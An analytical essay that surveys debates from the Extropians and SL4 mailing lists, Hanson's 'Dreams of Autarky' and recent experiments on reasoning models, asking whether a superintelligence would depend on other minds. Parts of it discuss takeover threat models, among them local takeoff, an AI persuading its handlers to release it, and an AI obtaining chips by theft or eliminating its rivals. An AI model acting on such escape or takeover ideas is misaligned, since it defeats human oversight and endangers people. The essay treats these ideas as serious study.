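# Would a superintelligence need other minds? The economic and social arguments

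## What the question asks and where it was argued

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. People who write about the future of artificial intelligence have long disagreed about whether such a mind could do without others. Even gifted people depend on others for nearly everything, including food, tools, language and most of what they know. Some writers expect a superintelligence to depend on others in much the same way, because specialists who trade produce more than any one of them could alone. Others think intelligence is fundamentally social, so a solitary superintelligence is close to a contradiction. A third group disagrees with both and holds that a sufficiently capable AI could do by itself whatever now requires a society.

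Much of the argument took place around 2000, on two email lists and in a few essays by people who wrote to them. One of these essays, "Dreams of Autarky" by the economist Robin Hanson, criticizes futurists' visions of autarky, which means producing what one needs without exchange. If a superintelligence needs others, a single AI project will find it hard to get far ahead of the rest of the world, and humans may keep some standing as partners. Otherwise, the first superintelligence might have no reason to keep anybody else around.

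### Superintelligence and singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard definitions of both terms. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described a superintelligence as an intellect far smarter than even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, among them social skills, creative scientific work and general wisdom. The wording "greatly outperforms" comes from his *FAQ* entry on superintelligence (1998), which he posted to one of the email lists that August. Under either definition, the intellect could run on one computer, a network of computers or a human brain with extra circuitry, and it might or might not be conscious. Because the list of fields includes social skills, a superintelligence is by definition superb at dealing with other minds, but that is no evidence that it needs them.

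Some things that look superhuman fall outside the definition. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, doesn't qualify because it is good at only one thing. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also excluded corporations and the scientific community, because they do many things worse than a single person does (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community") and are "not sufficiently integrated" to count as intellects.

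Damien Sullivan did not accept the exclusion. In a list message included in the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he argued that firms already are superintelligences. He pointed out that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies can build them because language, money, writing and law let large numbers of people cooperate for long periods. On Sullivan's usage, a superintelligence is made of other minds, so it obviously needs them. Bostrom's usage leaves the question open, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

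Under Bostrom's definition, a network of computers can qualify as one intellect while a network of scientists cannot, because the computers work together more tightly. Bostrom didn't specify how tightly the parts must work together to count as one. This is a particular problem for software because, as Bostrom noted, an extra copy of an artificial mind costs next to nothing once the hardware is there. Suppose a thousand copies of one AI divide up a job and pass each other their results. Two people could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether it needs other minds. Someone who counts the copies as one mind will conclude that the AI needs nobody, while someone who counts a thousand minds will conclude that each needs the other 999.

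The second term is "singleton," which Bostrom (2005) used in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart would all qualify. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton without a ruler, in which all advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values and so act as one. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

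A singleton need not be a single mind. In *Singleton and programming* (1998), while still looking for a good definition, Bostrom wrote that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind" and that a singleton might contain many independent minds, such as human ones. Two equally strong superintelligences on one planet would form a singleton only if they acted together, and a world republic with no AI at all would also be one. The 2005 paper describes a mixed case, in which a superintelligent machine enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise leaves its inhabitants alone, or deliberately breeds diversity inside itself because diversity serves its goals. Proving that a superintelligence must have many minds around it would therefore not rule out a singleton, since those minds could all live under it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will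 eventually form a singleton, but this is a forecast about coordination and doesn't commit him to a future with only one mind.

### Four things "needing others" can mean

A mind might need others to think at all. A child who grows up without hearing or seeing anyone use a language does not acquire one, and probably never develops some kinds of thought either. If every kind of intelligence depends on other minds in this way, nobody could build a solitary superintelligence, however much computing power they had. This is a very strong claim, because it has to hold for every possible design and not only for brains that evolved in groups.

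Production and growth create a different need. An AI could think brilliantly on its own and still be unable to make more of the hardware it runs on. By Bostrom's figures, in the late 1990s it took about 400 engineers to produce a new chip, and a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion. The factory also relied on suppliers of machines, chemicals and power, each with its own specialists. This need also comes in degrees. A cold country that imports its coffee would be worse off without the trade, but it would not collapse. Similarly, showing that a superintelligence would gain from exchange does not show that it could not manage without it.

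A superintelligence might also want company, just as a retired chess player with a good pension may need nobody's labour and still want an opponent. Whether it would depends on its motives, and Bostrom warned against assuming that these would resemble human ones. For example, it might care only about making as many paperclips as possible. Its origin could also matter. In the *FAQ* entry, Bostrom distinguished "weak" superintelligence, roughly a human-like brain running at high speed, from "strong" superintelligence, which is both faster and better in kind. A copied human brain would presumably still want company, though at a thousand times normal speed it would find ordinary people very slow to talk to. A mind built from scratch might not want company, and if it did, it could perhaps make its own companions. A superintelligence that wants company therefore doesn't necessarily need anyone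 who already exists.

Finally, a mind may have to deal with others simply because they exist. The owners of two flats in one building may have no use for each other, yet they must agree on who pays for the roof. In *SI Comparative Advantage* ("SI" was the lists' shorthand for a superintelligence), the programmer Robert Bradbury (1999) imagined superintelligences with the mass of stars, which would track one another's paths through the galaxy and negotiate over fuel. Each might be as well off, or better off, if the rest had never existed. This kind of need lasts only as long as the others can cause trouble, and Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well be able to kill, persuade or block all its rivals.

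Arguments for one of these needs do not carry over to another. Evidence that groups reason better than individuals bears on thinking, and perhaps on production, but not on loneliness. Even if two powerful AIs would have to bargain, that is no reason to expect that there will be two. The first two needs matter most for the prospect of a lone AI, because either could stop one mind from getting far by itself. An AI would need to deal with others only if those others had survived.

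### Which others, and when

It also matters whether the other minds are human. An AI that cannot replace failed parts in its data centre needs human technicians. Once it has robots for the job, it can do without the technicians, though it might still buy its chip designs from another AI that specialises in them. Most of the economic arguments apply to specialists of any kind, human or not, so a superintelligence might need an entire economy without needing people in it. Anyone who hopes that mutual dependence will keep humans safe also has to show that a superintelligence would still depend on humans in particular.

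The answer may also depend on timing, since a superintelligence could rely on others at first and need them much less later. Bostrom's "fettered superintelligence" runs on an isolated computer and can reach the world only through typed text, so it depends completely on its handlers until it persuades one of them to let it out. He expected a mature superintelligence to soon develop molecular manufacturing, the ability to build things to atomic precision. It would then presumably have to buy far less from anyone.

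If an AI needs other people only while it is growing, that need still gives them time and a chance to refuse to help. How much time is uncertain, and Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. A need that lasted into maturity would be a much better guarantee, but it is harder to argue for, because by then the AI has had the chance to learn whatever its partners know.

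### The mailing lists

The older of the two lists belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992, four years after the first issue of their magazine *Extropy*. They coined "extropy" as an opposite of entropy. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* calls the list perhaps the institute's most important product, and the place where many people in the mid-1990s first met transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described a group centred in California that wanted every kind of technology as fast as possible and, along the way, an end to governments. One of More's original principles was "spontaneous order", the idea that order can arise without anyone directing it. It was natural for people with these views to ask whether a superintelligence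 would trade.

Hanson was a regular on the list, as were the programmer Hal Finney and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg. Bostrom also wrote there, as did the computer engineer Wei Dai and the young AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who appears in nearly every part of this debate. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a search tool for the archive, puts its original contents at about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The earliest messages are missing. In June 1999, Yudkowsky quoted another member's recollection that the list had once been for paying members only and that nobody had archived its early days. He compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

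The surviving record is uneven. People wrote fast, often in reply to a single sentence, and seldom revised. In his history, Bostrom admits that the quality varied a great deal but says the best exchanges were in some respects far ahead of anything in print. Yudkowsky took a similar view in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999). At its height, he wrote, the Extropians list was a group of very intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but readers complained of too many poor posts and too little about what to do.

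SL4 was Yudkowsky's more specialised list. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling an idea about the future is. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. In an invitation to an online chat, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky explained that the list was mainly for advanced topics rather than "rehashing the basics". Members could take it for granted that superintelligence was possible and argue about what it would be like. Dai and Bostrom posted there too, alongside Perry Metzger and Michael Wilson.

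### The argument by date

- September 1998: the Extropians list spent two weeks on the "singularity" of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who had predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Vinge himself took part. Hanson tried to hold everyone to Vinge's own version of the idea, and gave up when it turned out to be looser than he had assumed. The selection by Finney and colleagues preserves 15 of the messages.
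- August 1999: a bleak remark by Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, led the same list to comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at making everything. Bradbury offered an explanation of it on 16 August, and Yudkowsky (1999), under the same subject line, sent a short, sceptical reply to another member on 25 August.
- September 2000 and May 2002: further threads returned to the question.
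- 2004: on SL4, Metzger (2004), in *Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, disputed with Yudkowsky in January over whether natural selection would go on among superintelligences. That autumn a second thread took up Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution", with a long contribution from Wilson (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*.
- July 2008: Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, asked SL4 which of the two courses in his title would suit a pair of AIs that wanted to cooperate.
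- November and December 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a sudden runaway improvement.
- 2025 and 2026: both halves of the old argument came back. On LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started in 2009, the dispute was again about trade, and the author of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* reread that post for the site's review of 2024 and stood by it. Other researchers revived the claim that intelligence is social, and this time they had experiments on language models to offer for it.

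## The case that a superintelligence would depend on a wider economy

The fullest statement of the economic case is Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). Hanson posted a short version to the Extropians list on 9 September 1999 and finished a longer revision in September 2001. He and his intended readers expected enormous technological change within a century, but most smart, well-informed people did not. He thought futurists should look hard for their own biases before concluding that these people were wrong. Hanson proposed that futurists had a habit of expecting too much self-sufficiency from future machines and communities.

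### From cells to world trade

Hanson starts with biology. A cell makes most of what it needs internally, and a human body needs only water, air, food and a little warmth from outside. Our distant ancestors lived in tribes of a few tens of people. These tribes already had some division of labour, with members specialising and exchanging what they made, so each member was less able to cope alone. But the tribe needed little from outsiders, and for most people that remained true until a few centuries ago.

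Then towns, cities and eventually whole regions specialised. Goods sold in one place now come from far away, and their parts and raw materials come from other distant places. Hanson argues that the gains from specialising vastly outweigh the seemingly extravagant cost of all this transport, partly because specialists who work near one another improve much faster. He thinks these gains made the modern world rich.

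The last step in Hanson's argument is psychological, that human minds evolved in tribes and have not adapted to a larger economy. As evidence, he notes how willing people are to restrict foreign trade without realising how much of their wealth depends on it. He suspects that futurists make a similar mistake, perhaps unconsciously, and picture the economic unit of the future as a small, self-sufficient tribe. In the revised essay, he finds this picture behind six visions: space colonies, tiny general-purpose factories, human-level AI, one group suddenly outgrowing the rest of the world, anonymous digital credentials and privately chosen law.

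The psychology is the most speculative part of the argument, but the argument doesn't depend much on it. A bias could explain why people believe in self-sufficient machines even if such machines are possible. The evidence against a lone AI comes from economic history, and it holds whether or not futurists are biased.

### Human-level AI and local takeoff

Hanson used "human-level AI" to mean software that could pass the Turing test, in which a machine must fool someone talking to it from a distance into thinking it is human. He observed that small pieces of software are cheap to run and copy but expensive to adapt, because they depend heavily on the setting they were written for. Human workers cost more, but they have broad common sense and adapt easily. It had usually been cheapest to give machines the heavy calculation and people the tasks that need general knowledge. AI that could pass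 the Turing test would combine the strengths of both. Hanson thought machine copies of human minds might achieve this, but saw little prospect of it happening soon by any other route. He expected software to become "collectively much smarter than people" (the 1999 version lacks the word "collectively") long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass the test.

This forecast has done badly. A single language model can now hold a humanlike conversation, write programs and explain a tax form, and people adapt it to a new job mostly by telling it what they want. The economic argument is less affected, because independence in this sense means only that a program can cope outside the setting it was built for. Humans have always been independent in that way, yet they live almost entirely by trade. Language models also rely on many people, since their developers train them on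 text that millions of people wrote and run them on chips with a worldwide supply chain. A system can have general intelligence without being economically self-sufficient, and Hanson's essay tends to treat the two as the same thing.

Hanson also argued against a "local singularity", or local takeoff, in which one small project improves so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. By his figures, the world economy doubled about every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years before the industrial revolution, and every fifteen years or so in the twentieth century. He thought another acceleration was quite possible, but he doubted that one small part of the economy could accelerate alone, because advances in each part of the world depend on advances in all the others. For example, designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, but a richer world can afford to spend more and more on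 the problem. When regions were isolated from one another in the past, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

Hanson argued that a local takeoff would need a technology with two unusual properties, and he knew of none that had both. Progress in the technology would have to depend only on advances in the same area, which a small group could keep producing at will. That progress would also have to be enough by itself to let the group take over the world.

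The history of isolated regions is relevant only to the first property, and less directly than it seems. An isolated region could not learn from its neighbours, but a secretive AI project can keep its own progress to itself while still reading what everyone else publishes and buying what everyone else sells.

Hanson accepted that all these visions of self-sufficiency were possible "at some abstract level" and said the question was whether people would choose them, given what they cost. Very few people who dream of leaving the rat race for a tropical island ever go. Small isolated units are getting more capable, but small connected units are too, and they remain far ahead.

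This makes the argument depend on incentives, which can differ. A single AI choosing autarky might be enough to produce a lone superintelligence. Self-sufficiency also provides safety. In the 1999 version, Hanson noted in brackets that tribes "had much to fear from strong dependence on neighboring tribes", but the revision omits this. An AI that expected its suppliers to try to shut it down could have the same fear, and might accept being poorer to do without them.

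### Replies on the list

David Blenkinsop answered the day after the first version appeared. He said organisms look autonomous only if one ignores the ecology they live in, and suggested that people often leave out interdependence just to make a complicated world easier to think about. Hanson replied that he had meant autonomous compared with people today.

Blenkinsop had a stronger objection. Someone who stages a coup seizes control of the soldiers and tanks, and is then more likely to try to control the economy than to destroy it. A group with a sudden technological lead might do the same to the whole world. I find no good answer to this in Hanson's essay.

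A conqueror can depend on the worldwide division of labour as much as anyone else and still control it. That dependence would give the conqueror a reason to keep other people working, but it would not prevent the conquest.

Blenkinsop also warned against doubting a technology because its consequences would be dramatic. That would be like someone around 1900 concluding that radio must be a long way off because they feared it would let an empire command armies across the globe. But he agreed with Hanson that technology advances by halting trial and error, which makes a purely technological coup unlikely.

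In his reply of 17 September, Hanson said a military takeover of the world was improbable, partly because people have long feared one and watch for it. People who worried about a local takeoff thought few would be watching for it or able to stop it. He found this worry hard to take seriously and wanted to know why other people's intuitions differed so much from his.

Yudkowsky replied that people disagreed because they pictured the technology differently. He thought even crude nanotechnology could conquer most countries if it could get past security and set off small explosions in exactly the right places. Hanson thought this vastly underestimated the difficulty, and compared it to Pinky and the Brain, two cartoon mice whose plans to take over the world fail in every episode.

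Yudkowsky and Hanson were closer on how large a group a sudden takeover would need. Yudkowsky expected it to need at least a small country or a major corporation, and more likely a large country. He thought a small lab could manage it only if AI had already partly automated design by the time somebody built an assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom. Hanson accepted the point about size, and in the revised essay "a small country or large corporation" makes the leap.

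Yudkowsky's exception matters here because a superintelligence would automate design almost by definition. Hanson's own analysis of tiny factories also depends on automation. He estimated that manufacturing took about 15% of GDP, and physical capital for manufacturing about 5%. Control over individual atoms would directly reduce only the cost of that capital. To make nearly all manufacturing cheap, a factory would also have to handle quality control, waste and errors without human help, which required AI far beyond anything available in 2001. So the self-sufficient factory looked implausible largely because it needed advanced AI, which we already assume exists when we ask what a superintelligence could do.

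In July 2000, Chris Hibbert told Hanson that the essay underplayed how much people rely on one another for inventions and discoveries, as well as for goods. Hanson replied that he had emphasised this less because the case "isn't quite as strong here, though it is reasonably strong". This concession is significant because a local takeoff is mainly a claim about invention. Hanson's best evidence suggests that an AI would struggle to make its own chips, but is less informative about whether it could quickly outpace others in designing them.

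### Home factories and mountain men

Hanson had argued about self-sufficiency on the same list three years earlier. In September 1996, Dan Clemmensen predicted that molecular nanotechnology would make almost anything cheaper to produce locally than to ship from a central factory. A person would need only a design, matter and energy. Clemmensen expected that anyone could then leave the global economy and still live lavishly by the standards of the time, and that the existing economy would collapse.

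Hanson answered that cheap production would not remove the other reasons for having an economy. Someone would still have to invent new products, retool for them and market them. If the population exploded, for instance because people could copy minds into computers, there might not be enough land and sunlight for everyone to live apart. Others might not respect the property of dropouts with inferior weapons. And a life that was lavish by old standards could still be very poor compared with life inside the economy. He pointed out that he and Clemmensen could live as mountain men whenever they liked, with guns and flashlights that earlier mountain men couldn't afford.

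A reply, apparently from Clemmensen, argued that retooling is almost built into nanotechnology and that people might swap designs informally, as cooks trade recipes. Rich Artym, whom Hanson quoted in his next round of answers, complained that Hanson kept missing the point that the means of production would become cheap as well as the products. Clemmensen admitted that his view of relative costs was a gut feeling, and Hanson asked only that people who speculate about such things acknowledge the uncertainties up front.

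By the end of the month they had narrowed the dispute. In Hanson's reconstruction, someone with an acre of land gives up a small part of it for a first machine and soon has an acre full of machines. The owner might leave the economy if free designs were not much worse than private ones and if producing things locally were nearly as efficient as using distant specialists. Hanson added that people had been able to drop out for a very long time. Clemmensen said he was claiming more than that, since he was fairly lazy and disorganised and suspected much of humanity was too.

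Hanson's argument is the stronger one for humans, because a household with a wonderful machine would still want other people's designs, and better ones would keep appearing in the economy it had left. A superintelligence, however, could write its own designs. Bradbury argued in August 1999 that if superintelligences around different stars all had nanotechnology, only designs would be worth sending between them, and the receiver could often work out the design for itself. He therefore expected little galactic trade, except perhaps in gossip and news. Hanson's objections about land, energy and weapons would still apply to a superintelligence, but they are reasons to secure and defend resources rather than reasons to need partners.

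### Money, experiments and the pace of change

In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's prediction for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and Max More was one of the thirteen who did. More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive eventually, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow almost automatically. He doubted even more that it would transform the world within days or weeks.

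Max More argued that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything on a large scale, it would need a lot of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around them. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics came before the superintelligence.

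In the list discussion that followed, partly preserved in the selection by Finney and colleagues, Finney suggested that labs might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that growth had long been like that. He also observed that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of human brains, while a century of ever faster computers had barely affected it. This is decent evidence that faster thinking alone does not produce faster growth, but weaker evidence about machines that can also do the work that follows from the thinking.

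Not all of More's obstacles show that a superintelligence would need others. Waiting for an experiment slows a mind down whether or not it has company. Firms with existing staff and habits reorganise slowly, but an AI might start new firms without either. Money and physical resources are the real constraint, at least early on. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who also commented, thought that anyone who leapt ahead would still need the rest of humanity to command physical power. Vinge answered that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure, though neither of them estimated how soon.

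In a message from August 1998, another contributor, or perhaps More himself, doubted that each superintelligence would do everything alone and compared superintelligences to today's rich business people. Oil companies, for example, build hospitals in central Africa, even though the rich might seem to have no need of the poor. The comparison doesn't help much, because the oil is in Africa and the companies want permission to extract it.

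### Sandberg's answer to Assange

In August 1999, Julian Assange used natural selection to argue that superintelligences motivated to control the hardware that superintelligences run on would proliferate, and that "others will become food". He called it "nothing short of religious faith" to expect them to do anything with humanity except grind it up for spare atoms. Rob Harris objected that humans would choose the first set of motives, and that the influence of those motives would fade with each revision but probably never vanish, like the last specks of dirt in a shirt after many washes.

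Anders Sandberg raised the question of comparative advantage. When another member asked what that was, Bradbury described it as being better placed than others to do something because of one's location or knowledge. Hibbert pointed out that this left out the surprising part, which is that even the worst producers are worth trading with. But he immediately began to doubt his own argument, writing that it might hold at any given moment, but that over the long term competition removed the worst producers from the population.

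Yudkowsky remarked that chimpanzees don't tend to take janitorial jobs. Another member, Lee Daniel Crocker, suggested that humans need only produce something worth slightly more to a superintelligence than their atoms and energy, perhaps entertainment. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence that wanted entertainment could build far more entertaining creatures out of the same atoms.

In a message of 17 August, Sandberg rejected the "instant god" scenario, in which the first AI improves itself so quickly that it becomes nearly all-powerful. His main answer was that AIs would improve continuously and find it highly advantageous to outsource work as they rose, whether or not humans would be useful to a finished superintelligence. An AI might be too busy designing its new cognitive core to write its own user interface, for example, so it would hire another AI to do that and pay with an old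 core. The result would be a long tail of connected economic entities, with the superintelligences at the far end. Eating people would be a bad idea in such a world, he argued, because the strongest AI would have rivals and partners almost as powerful as itself, and business ties even with the "ants".

This picture is more attractive than Assange's, but it assumes the gradual climb it is meant to support. The example is also flawed, because if the old core is hardware, the busy AI could keep it and run a copy of itself on it to write the interface. If the core is only software, the AI loses nothing directly by giving it away, but it gives a potential rival a mind nearly as good as its own. Outsourcing makes sense when the other party has something the AI lacks, such as spare hardware or a skill that would take too long to learn.

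### Workers who can be copied

The weakest step in all these arguments is the inference from human history to AI. Specialisation made humans rich, but humans have limits that software might not share. In July 1999 More wrote that even "superpowerful and ultraintelligent beings should benefit from cooperation and exchange". A list member called den Otter replied that he could hardly imagine why something able to expand and modify its own mind would need peers. He argued that if it ran into an obstacle, it could build more computing modules or try new ways of thinking, and Yudkowsky agreed.

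Much of what people gain by specialising is the time they would otherwise spend learning other trades. Suppose a trade takes ten years to learn and a working life lasts forty. Someone who learned four trades would have no time left to practise any of them, while four people who learned one each would have 120 working years between them but would have to exchange what they made. An AI could learn all four trades once and then run as many copies of the result as its hardware allowed, without any copy having to learn them again.

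The copies might still specialise, with one designing chips and another running the power supply, because switching between tasks takes time and each job needs its own information to hand. They would divide their labour as departments in a large company do, without trade between separate owners. Hanson's history shows that large systems of specialists outproduce small isolated groups, but not that the specialists must have different owners or goals.

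In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Sandberg argued that people have to specialise more as knowledge grows, so there must be some smallest group that could keep developing technology indefinitely. He guessed that its size was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. If the same is true for AI, a lone AI might need millions of workers, but they could all be copies of itself.

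However, each copy would need hardware and power to run, so the economic argument still holds for physical resources. An AI could not gain chip factories, mines or power stations just by copying itself. At first, other people would own nearly all of these, so an AI short of chips would have to buy them, persuade someone to provide them, or steal them. It would become less dependent as it acquired machinery that could make more machinery, but we can learn little from human economic history about how long that would take.

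Copying also doesn't add variety. A thousand copies start with the same knowledge and the same blind spots, and if solving a problem requires an idea the original would never have had, all thousand may miss it.

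## The case that intelligence itself is social, and the experiments offered for it

Copies of a mind share its blind spots, and some writers think this points to a deeper problem than a shortage of good ideas at work. They believe powerful thinking needs several minds from the start, because good reasoning comes from disagreement between different perspectives.

### Every jump as a new social unit

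The strongest recent statement of this view is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a short essay by three members of a Google research team. They call the usual picture of the singularity, a single enormous mind that lifts itself to godlike intelligence, "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

The essay argues mainly from history that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new social units, not better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence grew more with the size of the group than with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, so nobody had to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy put some of this shared intelligence into institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. To show that such a system can be more intelligent,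 in what it achieves, than the person running it, the essay gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

Evans and his co-authors see language models as the next step in this series. Developers train these models on an enormous record of people informing, persuading and correcting each other, so the models acquire social intelligence in a new medium. They infer that the next jump in intelligence will also involve many minds. They expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, in mixed teams that form and dissolve many times a day. Intelligence will grow "like a city", they argue, and policies meant to prevent a single runaway mind may be aimed at something that will never exist.

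The history supports the essay's argument less than it seems to. People could not enlarge or copy their brains, so connecting more of them was almost the only way for human intelligence to grow. An AI developer can also build a bigger network, let it think for longer or run it many times. The primate example even works against the essay. It relies on the hypothesis that primates evolved greater intelligence because life in a group demanded it. Group life may have caused the improvement, but what improved was the individual brain.

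The essay's picture of future agents is also compatible with a lone AI. In that picture, an agent with a hard problem makes copies of itself, gives them subtasks and combines their results, and a copy that gets stuck can start a smaller society. Every member of such a society could come from one original and serve one goal. Evans and his co-authors have a good case against a single undivided stream of thought, but a lone superintelligence would not have to think that way.

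### Pooled search and the scientific community

Anders Sandberg had put a more modest version of the idea to a mailing list in November 2001. The list was discussing a simulation in which individuals with different information about a maze pooled what they knew to find the best path. Another member thought this was artificial, because nobody really solved the problem together. Sandberg replied that the situation was probably very relevant in practice. If cooperation takes little effort, he argued, specialists who gather information separately and test different solutions will search much more broadly than one agent could. He thought pooling would work less well if cooperation takes a lot of effort, or if the solution is so narrow that the group learns little or nothing from wrong attempts.

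On this account, whether several searchers do better than one depends on the overhead of cooperating and the structure of the problem. Sandberg's condition requires only that the searchers look in different places, so they don't have to be separate minds.

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) came to the question from a dispute about whether any learning machine could improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers called this idea the "bootstrap fallacy", because every program they had built to improve itself had stopped improving. There was also a theoretical reason for doubt. Any learner needs a bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some explanations to others. A strong bias speeds up learning but can leave the learner stuck with a poor theory.

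John Storrs Hall answered with the example of the scientific community. A single scientist is slow to store things in long-term memory, grows old and dies. The community has none of these limits, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it could eventually learn. Individuals often have the wrong bias, but the community can try many biases until one fits some part of reality. He mentioned Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Hall suggested that even an individual with unlimited memory and lifespan might become too set in his ways to break with orthodoxy like that.

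Hall concluded that AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before self-improvement could compound without limit, so he expected a slower takeoff than Vinge and Bostrom feared. But he also wrote that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the scientific community, and that there may be some "more elegant" mechanism that does the same job. His argument shows that a learner needs a variety of biases, but leaves open whether they have to belong to different minds.

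Hall expected a slow takeoff partly because he predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming has turned out to be one of the things language models do best.

### Voices inside one model

Unlike Hall and Sandberg, Evans and his co-authors have artificial reasoners to study. They rely heavily on an experiment in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which two of them helped carry out. The experiment concerns reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained, by rewarding correct answers, to write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. The hypothesis is that these models reason by simulating an argument between several distinct perspectives, or a "society of thought".

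The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and similar subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including, for each reasoning model, one built from the same base. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four conversational behaviours in all the reasoning: posing a question and answering it, shifting to another perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

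The reasoning models did much more of this. R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile perspectives. For QwQ, the gaps were 46, 38 and 34 points, and it was also 29 points more likely to show conflict between perspectives. These figures control for the difficulty of each problem and the length of the reasoning. Controlling for length matters because a longer text has more room for all of these behaviors.

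The judge also divided each piece of reasoning into voices and assigned each voice a personality. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical checker and one that tended to recall similar reactions. The voices in the reasoning models varied more in agreeableness and neuroticism, and less in conscientiousness, than those in ordinary models. Earlier research had linked this pattern to successful human teams.

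To check the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of public debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). This shows that the judge can count real speakers, but because every debate had between two and eight of them, the test doesn't show how many voices it would find in the notes of one person who keeps changing their mind.

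Counting behaviours cannot show that they help, so Kim, Lai and colleagues also intervened in a model's internal activity. They used a small model with eight billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of features that are easier to interpret. One feature was active on words like "Oh!" that mark surprise or realisation, and about two thirds of the contexts that activated it were conversational. The researchers strengthened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

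Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature also raised accuracy, but only by about four points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind did.

When the researchers pushed the surprise feature in the opposite direction, accuracy fell only to 23.8%. If the model's ability depended on an inner conversation, accuracy should probably have fallen further, although other features may support the same behaviour. Strengthening the feature also made the model do almost six extra checks per puzzle and backtrack more readily when an approach failed. These habits help in Countdown, where a player mostly tries combinations until one works. A push towards trying something else would therefore help whether or not the model had anything that could be called a second voice.

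In the last set of experiments, the researchers took Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model not previously trained to follow instructions, and trained it by rewarding correct Countdown answers and, to a lesser extent, correct formatting. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. The reward did not favour dialogue, but the model began to question and contradict itself more, and by step 120 its reasoning contained two personas that used the word "we". Shifts of perspective became less frequent after about step 160, as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

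In a further experiment, the researchers trained some models on worked examples before the reward training. One group learned from written dialogues between several characters, and another from monologues that solved the same problems correctly. At step 40, the Qwen model that had seen dialogues scored about 38%, and the one that had seen monologues scored 28%. With a different small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the scores at step 150 were 40% and 18%. Starting with Countdown dialogues also sped up learning on an unrelated task, telling true political headlines from false ones.

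This is the best evidence in the paper that the form of the reasoning matters, because both groups saw the same problems and the same answers. But a Qwen model with no head start eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, and became more conversational as it did. So the dialogues helped Qwen learn faster but didn't give it an ability it couldn't have reached without them.

Evans and colleagues claim more than these results support. They write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of frontier reasoning models on hard tasks, but the interventions used small models, mostly on a number puzzle, and the evidence about the large models is a statistical association. They also stress that nobody trained the models to hold these inner debates. But the base models had already learned from human writing, which is full of people arguing, so reward training may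 have reinforced the most useful habits they had learned from it. A system trained differently might search just as well in a less conversational way.

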